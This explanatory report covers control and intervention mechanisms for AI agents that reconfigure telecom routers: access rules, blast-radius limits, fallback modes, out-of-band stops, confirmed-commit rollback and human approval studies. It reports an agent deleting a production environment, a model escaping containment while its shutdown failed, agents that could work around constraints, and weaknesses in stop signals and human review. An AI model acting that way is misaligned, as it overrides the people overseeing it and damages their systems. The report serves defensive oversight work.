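| YANG validation | CTL-13 | Passes, because 1,000 is a permitted metric |
| Access rules | CTL-7 | Passes, because the distribution agent may change metrics on R7 |
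| Risk class | CTL-1 | High, because R7 is a core router |
| Blast radius | CTL-2 | Stops the plan: 12 links against a limit of 10 |
| Rate limit | CTL-3 | Passes: 12 changes in a minute against a limit of 15 |
| Resource lock | CTL-10 | Reserves R7 and R9 until 04:10 |
| Time window and data | CTL-5 | The window is right, but the capacity table is out of date |
| Approval | CTL-8 | Two people have to approve |
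| Execution | CTL-16 | Software compares the network with its intended state |

The intent check catches plans that are valid but incomplete. Twelve metric increases would move all traffic off R7, but the operator asked for this only until 04:00, so the plan also needs 12 changes that bring the traffic back. YANG validation then checks for malformed values. Cui and colleagues require a configuration to pass this validation before it is queued for human approval, and they return any errors to the agent so it can try again.

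**Access rules.** NETCONF has an access control model, NACM, which Cui and colleagues would apply by registering each task agent as a separate user. A NACM rule specifies a group of users, a place in the YANG tree, the operations it covers (such as read, update or delete) and whether to permit or deny them. The router takes the rules in order and applies the first one that matches. Two rules would be enough for the distribution agent:

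1. Permit updates to the routing metric on R7's 12 links.
2. Deny every other change.

In the opposite order, the denial would match first and block the metric changes too.

NACM can restrict an agent to a single setting on a single link, but its rules can't limit the new value. An agent allowed to change a metric can set it to any number the YANG model allows. The router also identifies an agent only by the account that logs in. If a controller uses one account for all its work, the router can't identify which agent made a change, and the controller has to enforce each agent's rules itself.

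The second rule also blocks alternative actions. Kaptein and colleagues warn that constraints can lead agents to act in ways nobody anticipated. If the R7 agent could not raise the metrics but could do everything else, it might shut down the links instead. That would also move the traffic, but packets would be lost in the process.

CTL-2 limits an action's blast radius, meaning the devices, links, services, customers and traffic it could affect. The agent must abort any action above the limit unless a person overrides it. This plan affects 12 links and the limit is 10, so the operator can override the limit or split the plan into two jobs of six links. Splitting the plan still moves the same 400 Gbit/s to other routers, and it leaves R7 half empty between the jobs. The operator would do better to override the link limit for this plan only, keep the traffic limit in force, and have the agent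 pause after six links to measure voice delay.

Splitting also exposes a loophole, because the requirement applies to "each agent action" and the distribution agent changes one link at a time. If every NETCONF message counts as an action, all 12 changes pass without an override. The company should therefore count links per plan, and preferably also per night.

Rate limits stop agents from overwhelming a router or the management systems with changes. When an agent exceeds a limit, the system queues or rejects the extra requests, which can disrupt a plan already under way. If R7 accepted only six changes a minute and rejected the rest, half its links would have the new metric and half the old one. It is better to check the whole plan against the rate limit before the agent starts.

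CTL-10 requires an agent to lock the resources it is about to change. The lock records its owner, its scope and when it expires, and the system queues or rejects conflicting requests. This could prevent the conflict in the earlier example, where a second agent takes R9 out of service on the same night. But the R7 plan changes no settings on R9, so an agent that locked only the router it was configuring would leave R9 unprotected. The lock has to cover every resource the plan depends on and last until the traffic is back on R7.

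A NETCONF lock covers only one device's configuration, so locking several routers requires a shared system. That system must avoid deadlock, where one agent has locked R7 and is waiting for R9 while another has locked R9 and is waiting for R7. A common solution is to make every agent request locks in the same order, such as by router number.

CTL-5 keeps agents within maintenance windows and requires them to check that their data is still valid. It stops the R7 plan because the agent used version 14 of the capacity table and version 15 is available. By then, an operator has needlessly considered an override for the plan. The company could avoid this by checking the data first.

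The agent would still need to check again just before execution, because the approvers might take several minutes to answer and R9 could lose a link in that time. If the agent has to alter the plan, the old approval should lapse, because the approvers agreed to a different set of changes.

CTL-8 lets a company specify which high-risk operations need human approval and pass each request along a chain of people until someone answers. If nobody answers by 02:00, the R7 job should not start. Requiring approval does not by itself ensure that the approvers can judge the plan well.

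Once the changes are in place, CTL-16 calls for the network's actual state to be compared continuously with its intended state. Agents must repair any difference automatically unless an operator has disabled automatic repair. If the intended state still lists R7's metrics as 10, another agent could find them set to 1,000 and change them back to 10 during the upgrade. The plan therefore has to update the intended state too, or the operator has to suspend automatic repairs on R7 until 04:00.

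### Five separate roles

CTL-6 separates five roles, each with its own credentials and permissions. On R7, the company might assign them as follows.

| Role | Who has it on R7 |
|---|---|
| Read | The network AI agent, which collects link loads |
| Propose | The generation agent |
| Validate | The validation agent, using the twin |
| Approve | Two operators |
| Execute | The distribution agent |

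The generation agent can then write a bad configuration but can't apply it, while the distribution agent can apply a configuration only after two people approve it.

The requirement only forbids one agent or operator from having all five roles without special authorisation, so a single agent could still have four of them. A company could add its own rule that whoever proposes a change may not validate, approve or execute it. Separate credentials don't guarantee independent checks. If the generation and validation agents use the same LLM and the same outdated capacity table, the validation agent may well repeat the original mistake.

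An incident at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025 involved an agent working with a person's permissions. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the Financial Times reported that the company's coding agent, Kiro, had decided to "delete and re-create the environment", which interrupted a cloud service. Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but Gizmodo reports that in this case AWS treated it as an extension of the engineer using it, whose permissions allowed the change without approval.

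AWS denies that AI caused the interruption and blames misconfigured access controls. It told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. According to The Decoder, AWS also called AI's involvement a coincidence and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. AWS says the interruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs in one region in mainland China. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

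Both accounts agree that the permissions were too broad. AWS is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the environment. But a script would have deleted it only if someone had written that step, whereas an agent can choose deletion as a way to reach a goal. A company can't assume that a permission is safe for an agent just because an engineer has had it for years without causing harm, since the engineer may have known never to use it.

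If the R7 agent logged in with its operator's account, the router would apply the operator's access rules, and its log would name the operator as the author of all 12 changes. The agent should have its own account, with credentials that work only on R7's metrics and expire at 04:10. Wu and colleagues describe short-lived, narrow credentials as current best practice. They also explain that companies come to grant more access than most tasks need because permissions that suit a typical task are too narrow for unusual cases.

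### Conflicting instructions

CTL-12 ranks the sources of instructions. Human operators come first, then supervisor agents, then orchestrators (programs that coordinate other agents or systems), and finally autonomous agents. An instruction from a higher source overrides one from a lower source, and the lower source receives a notice.

This order has to depend on credentials rather than on authority claimed in a message's text. Otherwise a retrieved document containing the words "the duty operator has approved 12 links" could outrank a supervisor agent.

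A strict ranking can also give the wrong result in an emergency. Suppose two operators approve the R7 plan at 01:59, and at 02:00:41 a supervisor agent tries to pause it because voice delay has passed 30 ms. If the approval counts as an instruction from a human, it outranks the pause. A safer rule would let any of the four sources stop a job but only an equal or higher source restart it. The ranking also doesn't cover disagreements between two operators, so the company needs to decide in advance which operator is in charge of each job.

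Policies can also conflict. For example, a security policy may require some customers' traffic to pass through an inspection device that the path through R9 avoids. CTL-11 requires the system to resolve such conflicts by fixed priorities, such as security before routing, and to halt the action until the conflict is resolved or a human supervisor overrides it.

### Widening an agent's permissions

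CTL-9 allows a company to trust an agent gradually. The agent might start with read-only access, then make restricted changes and later act by itself. The company can reverse these steps if the agent's results get worse. Wu and colleagues also describe a newer method in which each agent's permissions depend on a trust score that rises while the agent follows policy and drops quickly when it breaks a rule.

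An agent needs many successes to justify a promotion. If it has made n changes of one type without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. To be reasonably sure that fewer than 1% of its changes fail, the company needs to see about 300 successful changes in a row. After 20 successful core router changes, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

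A company should widen an agent's permissions separately for each type of change. It will have far more results for simple changes than for risky ones, and 300 successful changes to customers' access lines are weak evidence of how the agent will handle R7. The company should also restart its count of successful changes when the supplier replaces the LLM.

Companies may also need to narrow permissions quickly. CTL-17 provides for this when the network is in poor health or under attack, for example by reducing an agent's access to read-only. But if the R7 agent became read-only at 02:00:28, after changing six links, it could neither finish the job nor undo the changes. An agent in the middle of a change should keep permission to restore the old settings, or another program should be ready to restore them.

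### Losing contact with the supervisor

CTL-14 requires every agent to support at least one of three fallback modes in case it loses its connection to the system that supervises it. In the table, the R7 agent loses contact at 02:00:28, after six changes.

| Mode | What the agent does | Effect on R7 | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-Safe | Aborts current and pending actions and becomes read-only | Six links have the new metric and six the old | Halfway through a change |
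| Fail-Hold | Completes the current action and refuses new requests | Depends on whether the "action" is one link or the whole plan | When the current action is causing the trouble |
| Fail-Local | Continues with the permissions it has stored | All 12 links change and later return to normal | When the operator has withdrawn permission or the network has changed |

Fail-Safe is a good choice before the first change because the network is still in a known state. After that, the name is misleading because Fail-Safe leaves the change half made. Fail-Hold avoids this only if the whole plan counts as one action, and even then the agent might refuse a request at 04:00 to bring the traffic back.

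Fail-Local would finish the R7 job properly on an ordinary night. But if the operator sent a stop command at 02:00:20 and the agent never received it, the agent would continue against the operator's wishes. Stored permissions should therefore expire soon after the job is due to end. The agent should also keep measuring voice delay itself and restore the old metrics if the delay exceeds 30 ms.

A bad change to the network may cause a loss of contact, so a company can't treat the loss as an unrelated accident. CTL-15 reduces the danger by requiring backup supervisory systems in separate places. The backup has to take over active jobs without repeating steps in a harmful way. Repeating the command "set the metric to 1,000" changes nothing, but repeating "add 990 to the metric" leaves a link at 1,990 when it should be at 1,000.

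### Risk ratings and the Rogers outage

Many of these limits depend on a risk rating. Under CTL-1, the agent itself rates each action before carrying it out, for example as low, medium, high or critical, and other software uses the rating to decide which approvals and limits apply. If the agent underestimates the risk of an action, that action therefore receives less scrutiny. CTL-2 has the same weakness, because the agent evaluates its own blast radius.

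An outage in Canada shows how much can depend on a rating. On 8 July 2022, more than 12 million customers of the network company Rogers lost mobile or fixed-line service, and many could not reach the emergency number 911. People made the change that caused the outage, and no AI agent was involved. *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a report by Xona Partners for Canada's telecommunications regulator, describes what went wrong.

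Rogers was upgrading its core network in seven phases. During the sixth, staff were cleaning up the configuration of the distribution routers, which connect the core to the rest of the network, when they deleted a filter that limited the routing information those routers passed on. The core routers received more routing information than they could process and began to fail within two minutes.

Rogers originally rated the upgrade as high risk. Rogers' algorithm took earlier successes into account, so the rating fell to medium and then, by the sixth phase, to low. At that level, staff did not have to test the change in a laboratory, examine it more closely or get approval from senior colleagues. Xona Partners found that this went against industry norms, which require close scrutiny and a laboratory test for such a change.

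The algorithm's mistake is easy to repeat with agents. Past success may show that a fault is less likely, but it doesn't make a fault less harmful. Suppose an agent's changes to small routers fail 2% of the time and each failure affects 500 customers, for an average of 10 affected customers per change. After a long run of successes, the agent moves on to a core router, where each failure affects 400,000 customers. Even if the failure rate drops to 0.5%, each change now affects an average of 2,000 customers, 200 times as many as before.

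Cui and colleagues suggest setting a risk level based on the scope of a change, the type of operation, the sensitivity of the policies involved, the agent's confidence and how often past changes were rolled back. The last two factors could reproduce the Rogers problem, because an overconfident agent with a good record would receive lower risk ratings. Rogers has since adopted a new algorithm that would have rated the change that caused the outage as high risk because of its type. Xona Partners consider the new algorithm more comprehensive but caution that it is complex and not yet proven in use.

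A simple remedy for both weaknesses is to keep a table of minimum ratings outside the agent. Any routing change on a core router might be rated at least high, whatever has happened before. The system would then use the higher of the agent's rating and the table's, so the agent could not reduce scrutiny below the minimum. The controller or the twin should also calculate the blast radius independently, counting everything the change could affect, including devices it doesn't alter directly. At Rogers, staff altered the distribution routers, but the core routers crashed.

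Even a good rating only determines how closely people review a plan, and they may still miss the fault. A fixed limit on the routing information that each core router accepted would have prevented the Rogers failure whatever the rating, but the company had not set one.

### Permitted steps that add up to harm

The July 2026 version of the problem statement appears to contradict itself. Wu and colleagues write that predefined rules cannot reliably constrain agents, because an agent may take a different path to its goal each time. Yet they define control as a "deterministic operational boundary" that a company sets before the agent acts.

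The objection is strong against rules that depend on predicting what an agent will write or plan, but much weaker against limits on actions. If a router is set to block the agent from deleting a filter, it does so whatever the agent's reasoning, so nobody has to foresee that reasoning. The limit works as long as the action passes through the software that enforces it.

But that software usually checks one action at a time, and several permitted actions can still do harm together. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this gap in current guardrails. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that is allowed to read a confidential database and send email. Either action can be harmless alone, but an email sent after the agent reads the database could leak its contents. The two agents that take R7 and R9 out of service on the same night are a similar case.

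The solution that Kaptein and colleagues propose is a rule that takes the agent's earlier steps into account:

probability of violation = f(agent, steps so far, next action, shared state)

The shared state is what the company knows about its other agents and systems. In these terms, ordinary access control is a special case that ignores the agent's earlier steps. The proposal is conceptual and has no experimental results. It also doesn't specify how a company should estimate the probabilities, which would be hard for rare failures.

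For networks, it is often simpler to limit the resulting state than to judge each step. A rule that R7 and R9 must never be out of service together works regardless of the order in which agents act, even if they have no information about each other. A rule that no core link may exceed 80% of its capacity would also catch a single agent that moved a little traffic every night for a month. The software has to check the rule and reserve the resources in one operation. Otherwise, two agents that request permission at the same moment could both receive it.

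Limits on states still depend on someone recognising a dangerous state in advance, so part of the original objection still applies. A company can find some of the missing limits by testing combinations of planned changes on the twin. If it has 10 changes scheduled for one night, there are 45 pairs and 120 sets of three to test. If two changes pass separately but fail together, the engineers can see which limit to add. This works only for the kinds of failure that the twin reproduces.

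## Stopping, correcting and undoing an agent's work

Limits set in advance protect only against failures that someone foresaw. When something else goes wrong, an operator or a supervising program has to step in, often when the agent's work is half done. Suppose the R7 agent has raised the metrics on seven of the 12 links, one every five seconds, when R9 starts to drop packets. Each change has moved about 25 Gbit/s to R9 and a smaller amount to other routers, so R9 is receiving 175 Gbit/s of extra traffic. It has room for only 165 Gbit/s because it lost a link last week. The other five changes are due in the next 25 seconds.

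### What each command leaves behind

ICON's four intervention requirements (INT-1 to INT-4) and its cancellation requirement (CTL-4) cover eight kinds of action. Wu and colleagues mention isolation and redirection without defining them, so both terms have their ordinary meanings in the table.

| Action | What it does | The agent afterwards | R7 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Suspends the work and keeps its state | Can continue from link 8 | Seven links changed |
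| Stop | Ends the work | Can't continue | Seven links changed, unless the stop includes a rollback |
| Isolation | Cuts the agent off from its tools or from other agents | May still be running, but can't reach R7 | Seven links changed |
| Redirection | Gives the running agent different work | Follows a new plan | Seven links changed, and others may follow |
| Cancellation | Withdraws an action, whether or not it has started | Free for other work | Old settings, if the operator cancels the whole job |
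| Rollback | Reverses changes already made | Depends on how much the operator reverses | Some or all links restored |
| Escalation | Passes a decision to someone with more authority | Waits for an answer | Seven links changed |
| Correction | Changes the agent's goal, limits, information or pending actions | Works from the new instructions | Seven links changed until the agent acts again |

Cancellation is the easiest of these to misunderstand. Under CTL-4, the system removes a queued action without side effects. It ends an action that is under way gracefully and reverses it where feasible, and it treats the cancellation of a completed action as a request for rollback. Cancelling the whole R7 job would therefore drop the five waiting changes and also reverse the seven finished ones. An operator who only wanted to protect links 8 to 12 might be surprised to see traffic return to R7, so an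 interface should have separate buttons for "cancel the remaining changes" and "cancel and undo everything".

### Pausing, stopping and reverting on R7

Pausing the agent leaves the operators free to choose any option, but R9 still receives 10 Gbit/s more than it can send. If the operators take five minutes to decide what to do, R9 could drop up to 3,000 gigabits. The actual amount would be lower because many programs send data more slowly when their packets are lost. Voice calls generally don't slow down, so callers would hear gaps.

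The rest of the network also keeps changing while the agent is paused, so the agent's readings of the link loads become outdated. Its locks on R7 and R9 may block the person trying to repair the fault. The agent should therefore read the loads again before it continues with link 8, and the operator needs a way to take over its locks.

Stopping without rollback leaves the network in the same condition as a pause, but without an agent ready to continue or undo the job. The operator has to check the records to find which seven links changed. Stopping this way can still be the right choice if the agent is issuing wrong commands and the operator doesn't trust it to reverse them, or if R7 is already restarting and can't take its traffic back.

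Of the three options, only reverting relieves R9, and the operator has to decide how much to revert. INT-2 suggests three levels.

At the workflow level, the supervisor reverses one or more steps and keeps the rest. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an agent is setting up a new device, and the supervisor undoes a failed script but keeps the system software the agent has already downloaded. On R7, undoing only the seventh change would reduce the extra traffic on R9 to 150 Gbit/s, which R9 can handle. If the reversal takes five seconds, R9 drops at most 50 gigabits.

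A task-level rollback reverses every change made since the task began. All seven metrics return to their old values, R9 returns to its normal load, and the upgrade has to wait for another night.

The context level covers all related tasks in the same context, such as a long conversation about one fault. Wu and colleagues describe it as an ultimate mechanism for when the whole line of investigation was wrong. Suppose that at 01:30 the same operator had asked the agent to reserve more of R9's capacity for voice, and the system counted both requests as one context. A context-level rollback would also remove that reservation, and removing it before the traffic had returned to R7 would harm the calls the operator was trying to protect.

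For R7, the best choice is to reverse the seventh change immediately and then decide, without time pressure, whether to correct the plan or undo the whole task. The system can reverse a step, task or context only if it has recorded which changes belong to each.

The order of steps also matters in escalation. If the R7 agent escalates and simply waits, R9 stays overloaded until somebody answers, so the agent should have standing permission to undo its last step before it escalates. INT-3 requires the system to preserve the agent's context and full reasoning trail when it hands over a decision, so that the next person doesn't have to start from nothing. Operators can escalate too, for example when the night shift has no authority to postpone an upgrade.

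### A stop that works without the agent

An LLM stuck in an endless reasoning loop may never process a stop command, and one that does process it may weigh it against its goal like any other text. Wu and colleagues therefore require emergency pauses and stops to work whatever state the LLM is in. They also require that the signal can be sent out of band, through a channel separate from the agent's usual connections, and that it does not disturb other agents.

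Components outside the agent could stop it on R7. The tool layer can refuse its next call, and the supervisory plane can withdraw its credentials. The supervisory plane can also connect directly to R7 and force the agent's NETCONF session to close with the "kill-session" command (Enns, 2011, *NETCONF Protocol*). It should withdraw the credentials at the same time, or the agent could reconnect.

Cutting off the LLM is less dependable because the distribution agent already has the approved list of changes and may be able to send the last five without any more text from the LLM. If several agents share one key to the LLM supplier's service, revoking the key would also halt agents in the middle of other repairs.

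INT-1 also distinguishes "command accepted" from "command applied". Suppose the supervisory plane orders a stop at 02:00:34 and the network AI agent's software acknowledges it at once, but the order takes two seconds to reach the distribution agent. R7 would still receive the change to link 8 at 02:00:35, after the operator's screen had shown the stop as accepted.

Wu and colleagues require the reply to give the target's state before and after the command, the result (completed, partially completed, failed or unknown) and the reason for any failure. The best evidence that a stop has worked is the state of R7 itself, which should show the expected settings and no further changes. Until they have checked this, operators should assume that an agent with an "unknown" result is still running.

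The draft also recommends retries, but these can do harm by repeating a step, as a backup supervisor can. If the reply to "undo the last step" gets lost and the system resends the command, R7 may undo two steps. Giving each command its own number solves this, because the receiver can recognise a repeat and ignore it.

A stop mechanism can also fail without anyone noticing. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a person acknowledged an alert about a research model within minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours.

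### What existing systems can do

In July 2026, Wu and colleagues found the available intervention tools immature and mostly tied to individual agent frameworks, the software that developers use to build agents. Companies can instead use general methods, such as ending the agent's process, revoking its keys, suspending its account or blocking its network traffic. These can work, but ending a process preserves no state and leaves no trace. It also can't target a single type of action, so an operator couldn't use it to block metric changes while letting the agent keep measuring voice delay.

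The frameworks have a few built-in controls. LangGraph can pause an agent, ask a person for guidance and resume, but developers have to write this into the agent's code, and a supervisor outside the framework has no interface for triggering it. CrewAI lets developers limit how many times an agent repeats a task, which ends an infinite loop but would not prevent 12 quick, harmful changes. Microsoft's Agent Control Toolkit has a kill switch that halts or restricts an agent when it violates a set condition on risk, policy or trust. Wu and colleagues note that it has not been shown to work across frameworks.

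They report no stopping or recovery times for any of these tools. OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November 2026, describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The company repeated the 35-second figure on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes how the system works. A monitoring program sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and blocks the request if it doesn't. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay, which comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier permissions. The agent doesn't have to cooperate at any point, as INT-1 specifies.

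The 35 seconds would be too long for R7. If the order came at 02:00:31, just after the seventh change, the stop might not take effect until 02:01:06. The agent would already have made its last change at 02:00:55, and R9 would be receiving 300 Gbit/s of extra traffic but would have room for only 165. The 35 seconds also covers only the model's output. A network company needs to know how long commands keep reaching the routers after a stop order, and how long the traffic then takes to recover.

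Control Room also fails closed, so if it breaks down or someone tampers with it, the jobs it covers get no more output. That suits research, where an interrupted job can usually wait. In a network, it could stop many agents at once, halfway through their changes, so it helps if the routers can restore themselves.

### Changes that undo themselves

NETCONF has an optional feature for undoing changes, called the confirmed commit. A router that supports it applies a change provisionally and restores the old configuration unless it receives confirmation in time.

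1. The distribution agent locks R7's configuration.

2. It writes the new metrics into the candidate configuration, a draft stored on the router that has no effect on traffic.

3. It sends a commit command marked "confirmed", with a time limit of 120 seconds. R7 applies the draft and starts a timer. If R7 can't apply every change in the draft, it applies none of them.

4. The agent or the supervisory plane measures voice delay and the load on R9.

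5. If the results are good, an ordinary commit command makes the change permanent. If they are bad, a "cancel-commit" command restores the old metrics at once. If R7 receives neither command, it restores them when the timer runs out.

6. The agent releases the lock.

The default limit is 600 seconds. The agent can also change the links one at a time by sending a new confirmed commit for each, which restarts the timer. If the agent froze after the seventh change at 02:00:30, R7 would revert at 02:02:30 without any instruction. That is too slow to prevent dropped calls, so the feature is useful only as a backup to a quicker stop.

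R7 reverts even sooner if the connection breaks, because under the rules Enns sets out, the router must restore the old configuration as soon as the session that made the change ends for any reason. Forcibly closing the session therefore both stops the agent and undoes its unconfirmed changes. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF*, part of its router manual, adds that the automatic reversal restores access if the change cut off the connection.

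A good change sometimes breaks the connection briefly, and reversing it immediately would be a nuisance. To avoid this, the agent can add a "persist" code to its commit. The change then survives the disconnection until the timer runs out, and any session that supplies the code can confirm or cancel it. A contributor to the IETF's *RFC 6241 Ambiguity* discussion considers this the main benefit of the code.

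The code is also useful for supervision. If the agent confirms its own changes, the timer protects the network from a lost connection but not from the agent's bad judgement. The company could instead have the supervisory plane send the confirmation, but only after it has checked R9 independently.

Pausing the agent doesn't pause R7's timer, so if the operator takes three minutes to decide, R7 may already have reverted the changes. The agent's saved state would still list seven links as changed, and if the agent resumed from link 8, it would change only the last five.

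Restarts need particular care because the job is to upgrade R7, which will restart it. If R7 restarts before the change is permanent, it must restore the old metrics. Some routers also keep a separate startup configuration, and the agent has to copy the new metrics into it. If the agent skipped this copy or didn't make the change permanent, R7 would return from the upgrade with its old metrics and attract its usual traffic before anyone had tested it.

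Not every router offers confirmed commit. It requires a candidate configuration, and Nokia's routers don't advertise confirmed commit if the candidate configuration is disabled. It also covers only configuration changes, so it can't reverse a command to restart a device.

### Changes that span several devices

The job is unusually easy to reverse because all 12 metrics are on R7. Many changes involve several routers, each with its own timer for reverting unconfirmed changes. Suppose an agent changes a customer's VPN on five routers, but its confirmation reaches only four. The fifth reverts while the others keep the new settings, and the VPN may stop working even though every router worked correctly.

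Enns separates changes that may succeed on some devices and fail on others, such as adding a time server, from changes that must succeed on every device or none, such as a VPN change. For a VPN change, a program should lock all the routers, save and validate their configurations in parallel, apply and test the change, and only then make it permanent. If a step fails, the program restores every router it has changed. Enns concedes that a complete guarantee across devices is "prohibitively expensive", but these steps reduce the number and length of the periods when a failure can split the network.

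Rollback support on every router therefore does not guarantee that an agent's whole job can be rolled back. Some program has to keep a list of the affected routers and check each one afterwards. It should not be the agent that made the change, which may have crashed.

### When the repair tools go down too

Meta, then called Facebook, lost its whole network for about six hours on 4 October 2021. No AI agent was involved. According to the company's account, quoted on a mailing list of the network engineers' association NANOG, staff doing routine maintenance issued a command to assess the capacity of the backbone, the network that connects Meta's data centres. The command unintentionally disconnected the entire backbone, and an audit tool that should have blocked it failed because of a bug.

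Meta's Domain Name System (DNS) servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into network addresses, could then no longer reach the data centres, so they withdrew the announcements that told other networks how to find them. This made the servers unreachable "even though they were still operational", according to the account, which is quoted in an article in Communications of the ACM.

Meta's engineers could not reach the data centres through the usual networks because those were down. Many of their internal tools for investigating outages relied on DNS and had also stopped working. Meta's out-of-band access, which is meant for such emergencies, was down too, so recovery required people on site. BTW Media notes that this account comes from the executive responsible for Meta's infrastructure, not from an independent investigation. However, Meta had little reason to invent the loss of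 its emergency access.

A confirmed commit might have helped, because a router that reverts its configuration by itself doesn't need tools, DNS or anyone with access. But Meta has not revealed the exact command, and if it wasn't a configuration change, the routers would have had nothing to revert.

The outage shows that a separate channel may share hidden parts with the network it is meant to rescue. If the stop command for the R7 agent looks up the agent's address through DNS, or crosses R9, it may fail when it is needed. Meta's engineers presumably believed that their out-of-band access was independent. A company can find out whether its channel is independent only by switching off the normal network and DNS in a test area and trying to stop an agent.

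### What a rollback can't restore

A rollback restores settings but may not restore the service that depended on them. Putting R7's metrics back does not recover the packets R9 dropped or the calls people gave up on, which may have included an emergency call. A firewall that restarts may also lose its record of the connections passing through it, so customers have to reconnect even if its configuration is identical to the old one.

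Later changes may also depend on the one the operator wants to undo. Suppose all 12 links have changed and, at 02:20, a second agent detects that R7 is empty and shuts down two of its links for repair. At 02:30 the operator finds a problem on R9 and restores R7's old metrics, which returns the traffic to a router with only ten links. Restoring the same metrics was safe at 02:15 but is now dangerous because two links are down. The system should test a rollback on the digital twin like any other change, unless the damage is too severe to wait.

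Restoring a whole configuration can erase other people's work. If an engineer adds a filter to R7 at 02:01 to block an attack and R7 reverts at 02:02, the filter disappears. Enns strongly recommends locking the configuration to prevent this, but the lock would have kept the engineer from adding the filter. For an urgent repair, reversing only the agent's changes, one setting at a time, is safer than reloading a saved copy of everything.

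A rollback can fail. NETCONF has a "rollback-failed" error for some of these cases, and an operator who receives it may not know which settings are in force.

Operators therefore shouldn't approve a risky change just because the supplier calls it reversible. It is more useful to estimate how much harm the change could do between the first symptom and the end of the rollback. For R7, this is up to 50 gigabits of lost traffic if the system reacts in five seconds and perhaps 60 times as much if it takes five minutes.

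### Correcting the agent

Once R9 is safe, the agent still has the outdated capacity table and would probably propose the same plan again. INT-4 lists four ways to correct it.

| Correction | When it fits | Example for R7 |
|---|---|---|
| Refined intent | The agent misunderstood the goal | "Postpone the upgrade if voice delay would pass 30 ms" |
| Added constraint | The goal is right but a limit is missing | "Send no more than 150 Gbit/s of extra traffic to R9" |
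| Missing or corrected context | The agent relied on wrong or incomplete information | Version 15 of the capacity table |
| Edited pending actions | The operator knows which steps to change | Replace the five remaining changes with ones that use R4 as well |

The corrected table is the best remedy here because it removes the cause and lets the agent work out for itself that R9 can't take so much traffic. The 150 Gbit/s limit would also protect R9 tonight, but it would become a nuisance once engineers repaired the lost link, and somebody would have to remember to remove it.

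Editing the pending actions gives the operator the most direct control and doesn't require the agent to interpret anything. It is also the riskiest option under time pressure, because an error in the edited steps could cause a new fault. The edited plan needs the same checks as the original.

Refining the intent would not help much here, since the operator had already asked for a voice delay under 30 ms. Refining it would help if the agent had prioritized the 02:00 start over the calls.

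How far the rollback went also affects the correction. If the operator resets the agent's whole context, the agent may lose the record that R9 became overloaded and have to learn it again from version 15. If the operator keeps the context, the old table stays there next to the new one, and the agent might use either. Restarting the agent with only the current table and a short note of what happened is safer. The operator should then ask for a new plan and check that it no longer sends too much traffic to R9 before allowing any changes.

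## What human operators can review and decide

Someone has to check the corrected plan for R7, as two operators checked and approved the first one. The usual argument for approval screens and stop buttons is that an agent is safe if a person can review its work and step in. This is true only if the operator notices that something needs attention, understands what the agent is about to do, judges it correctly, has time to do all this, and has the authority to act. If any of these five conditions fails, a bad plan can get through. If each were met in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all five would be met in about 59%.

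Most of the evidence comes from people supervising coding agents and office assistants. None of the experiments described here involved changes to a communication network, so a network company should expect similar patterns but not the same percentages.

### Noticing a problem

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people Python programming tasks to complete with a coding agent that was designed to sometimes deliver faulty code. When the fault made the supplied tests fail, participants readily identified it. When the tests passed, participants found and fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 tasks, although the instructions had warned them that the tests covered only basic functions. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the fault remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

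The first R7 plan has this kind of fault, since it passed both YANG validation and the trial on the digital twin.

A visible failure made people more careful, but the effect may not have lasted. Participants caught the hidden fault in 12 of the 24 tasks that came right after a visible failure, and in 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the evidence is weak.

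Dissanayake and colleagues connect their results with older research on automation. People who work with a reliable machine tend to monitor it less, a tendency researchers call complacency. They also lose situation awareness, their knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. After 50 uneventful upgrades, an operator might know that the agent is moving traffic off R7 but not that R9 lost a link last week.

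Approval requests are supposed to prevent this by making people look at what the agent is about to do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests, while Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports 93%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

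In a more direct test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic compared these testers with an automated check that it makes itself. The testers worked in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, so an operator on a live network would probably be more careful. But the low stakes don't explain the decline, because they were just as low at the start of each session.

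### Understanding the action

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the agent had asked, but its request showed a command without its effects. On R7, a similar request would be to set the metric on link 2 to 1,000. The request is entirely valid, but it wouldn't show the operator that voice traffic is about to move to R9.

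*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compared four approval screens. Each of 80 volunteers saw 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction set by the user. In one, an agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor, but has built the file from invoice details that the user said not to send.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
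|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

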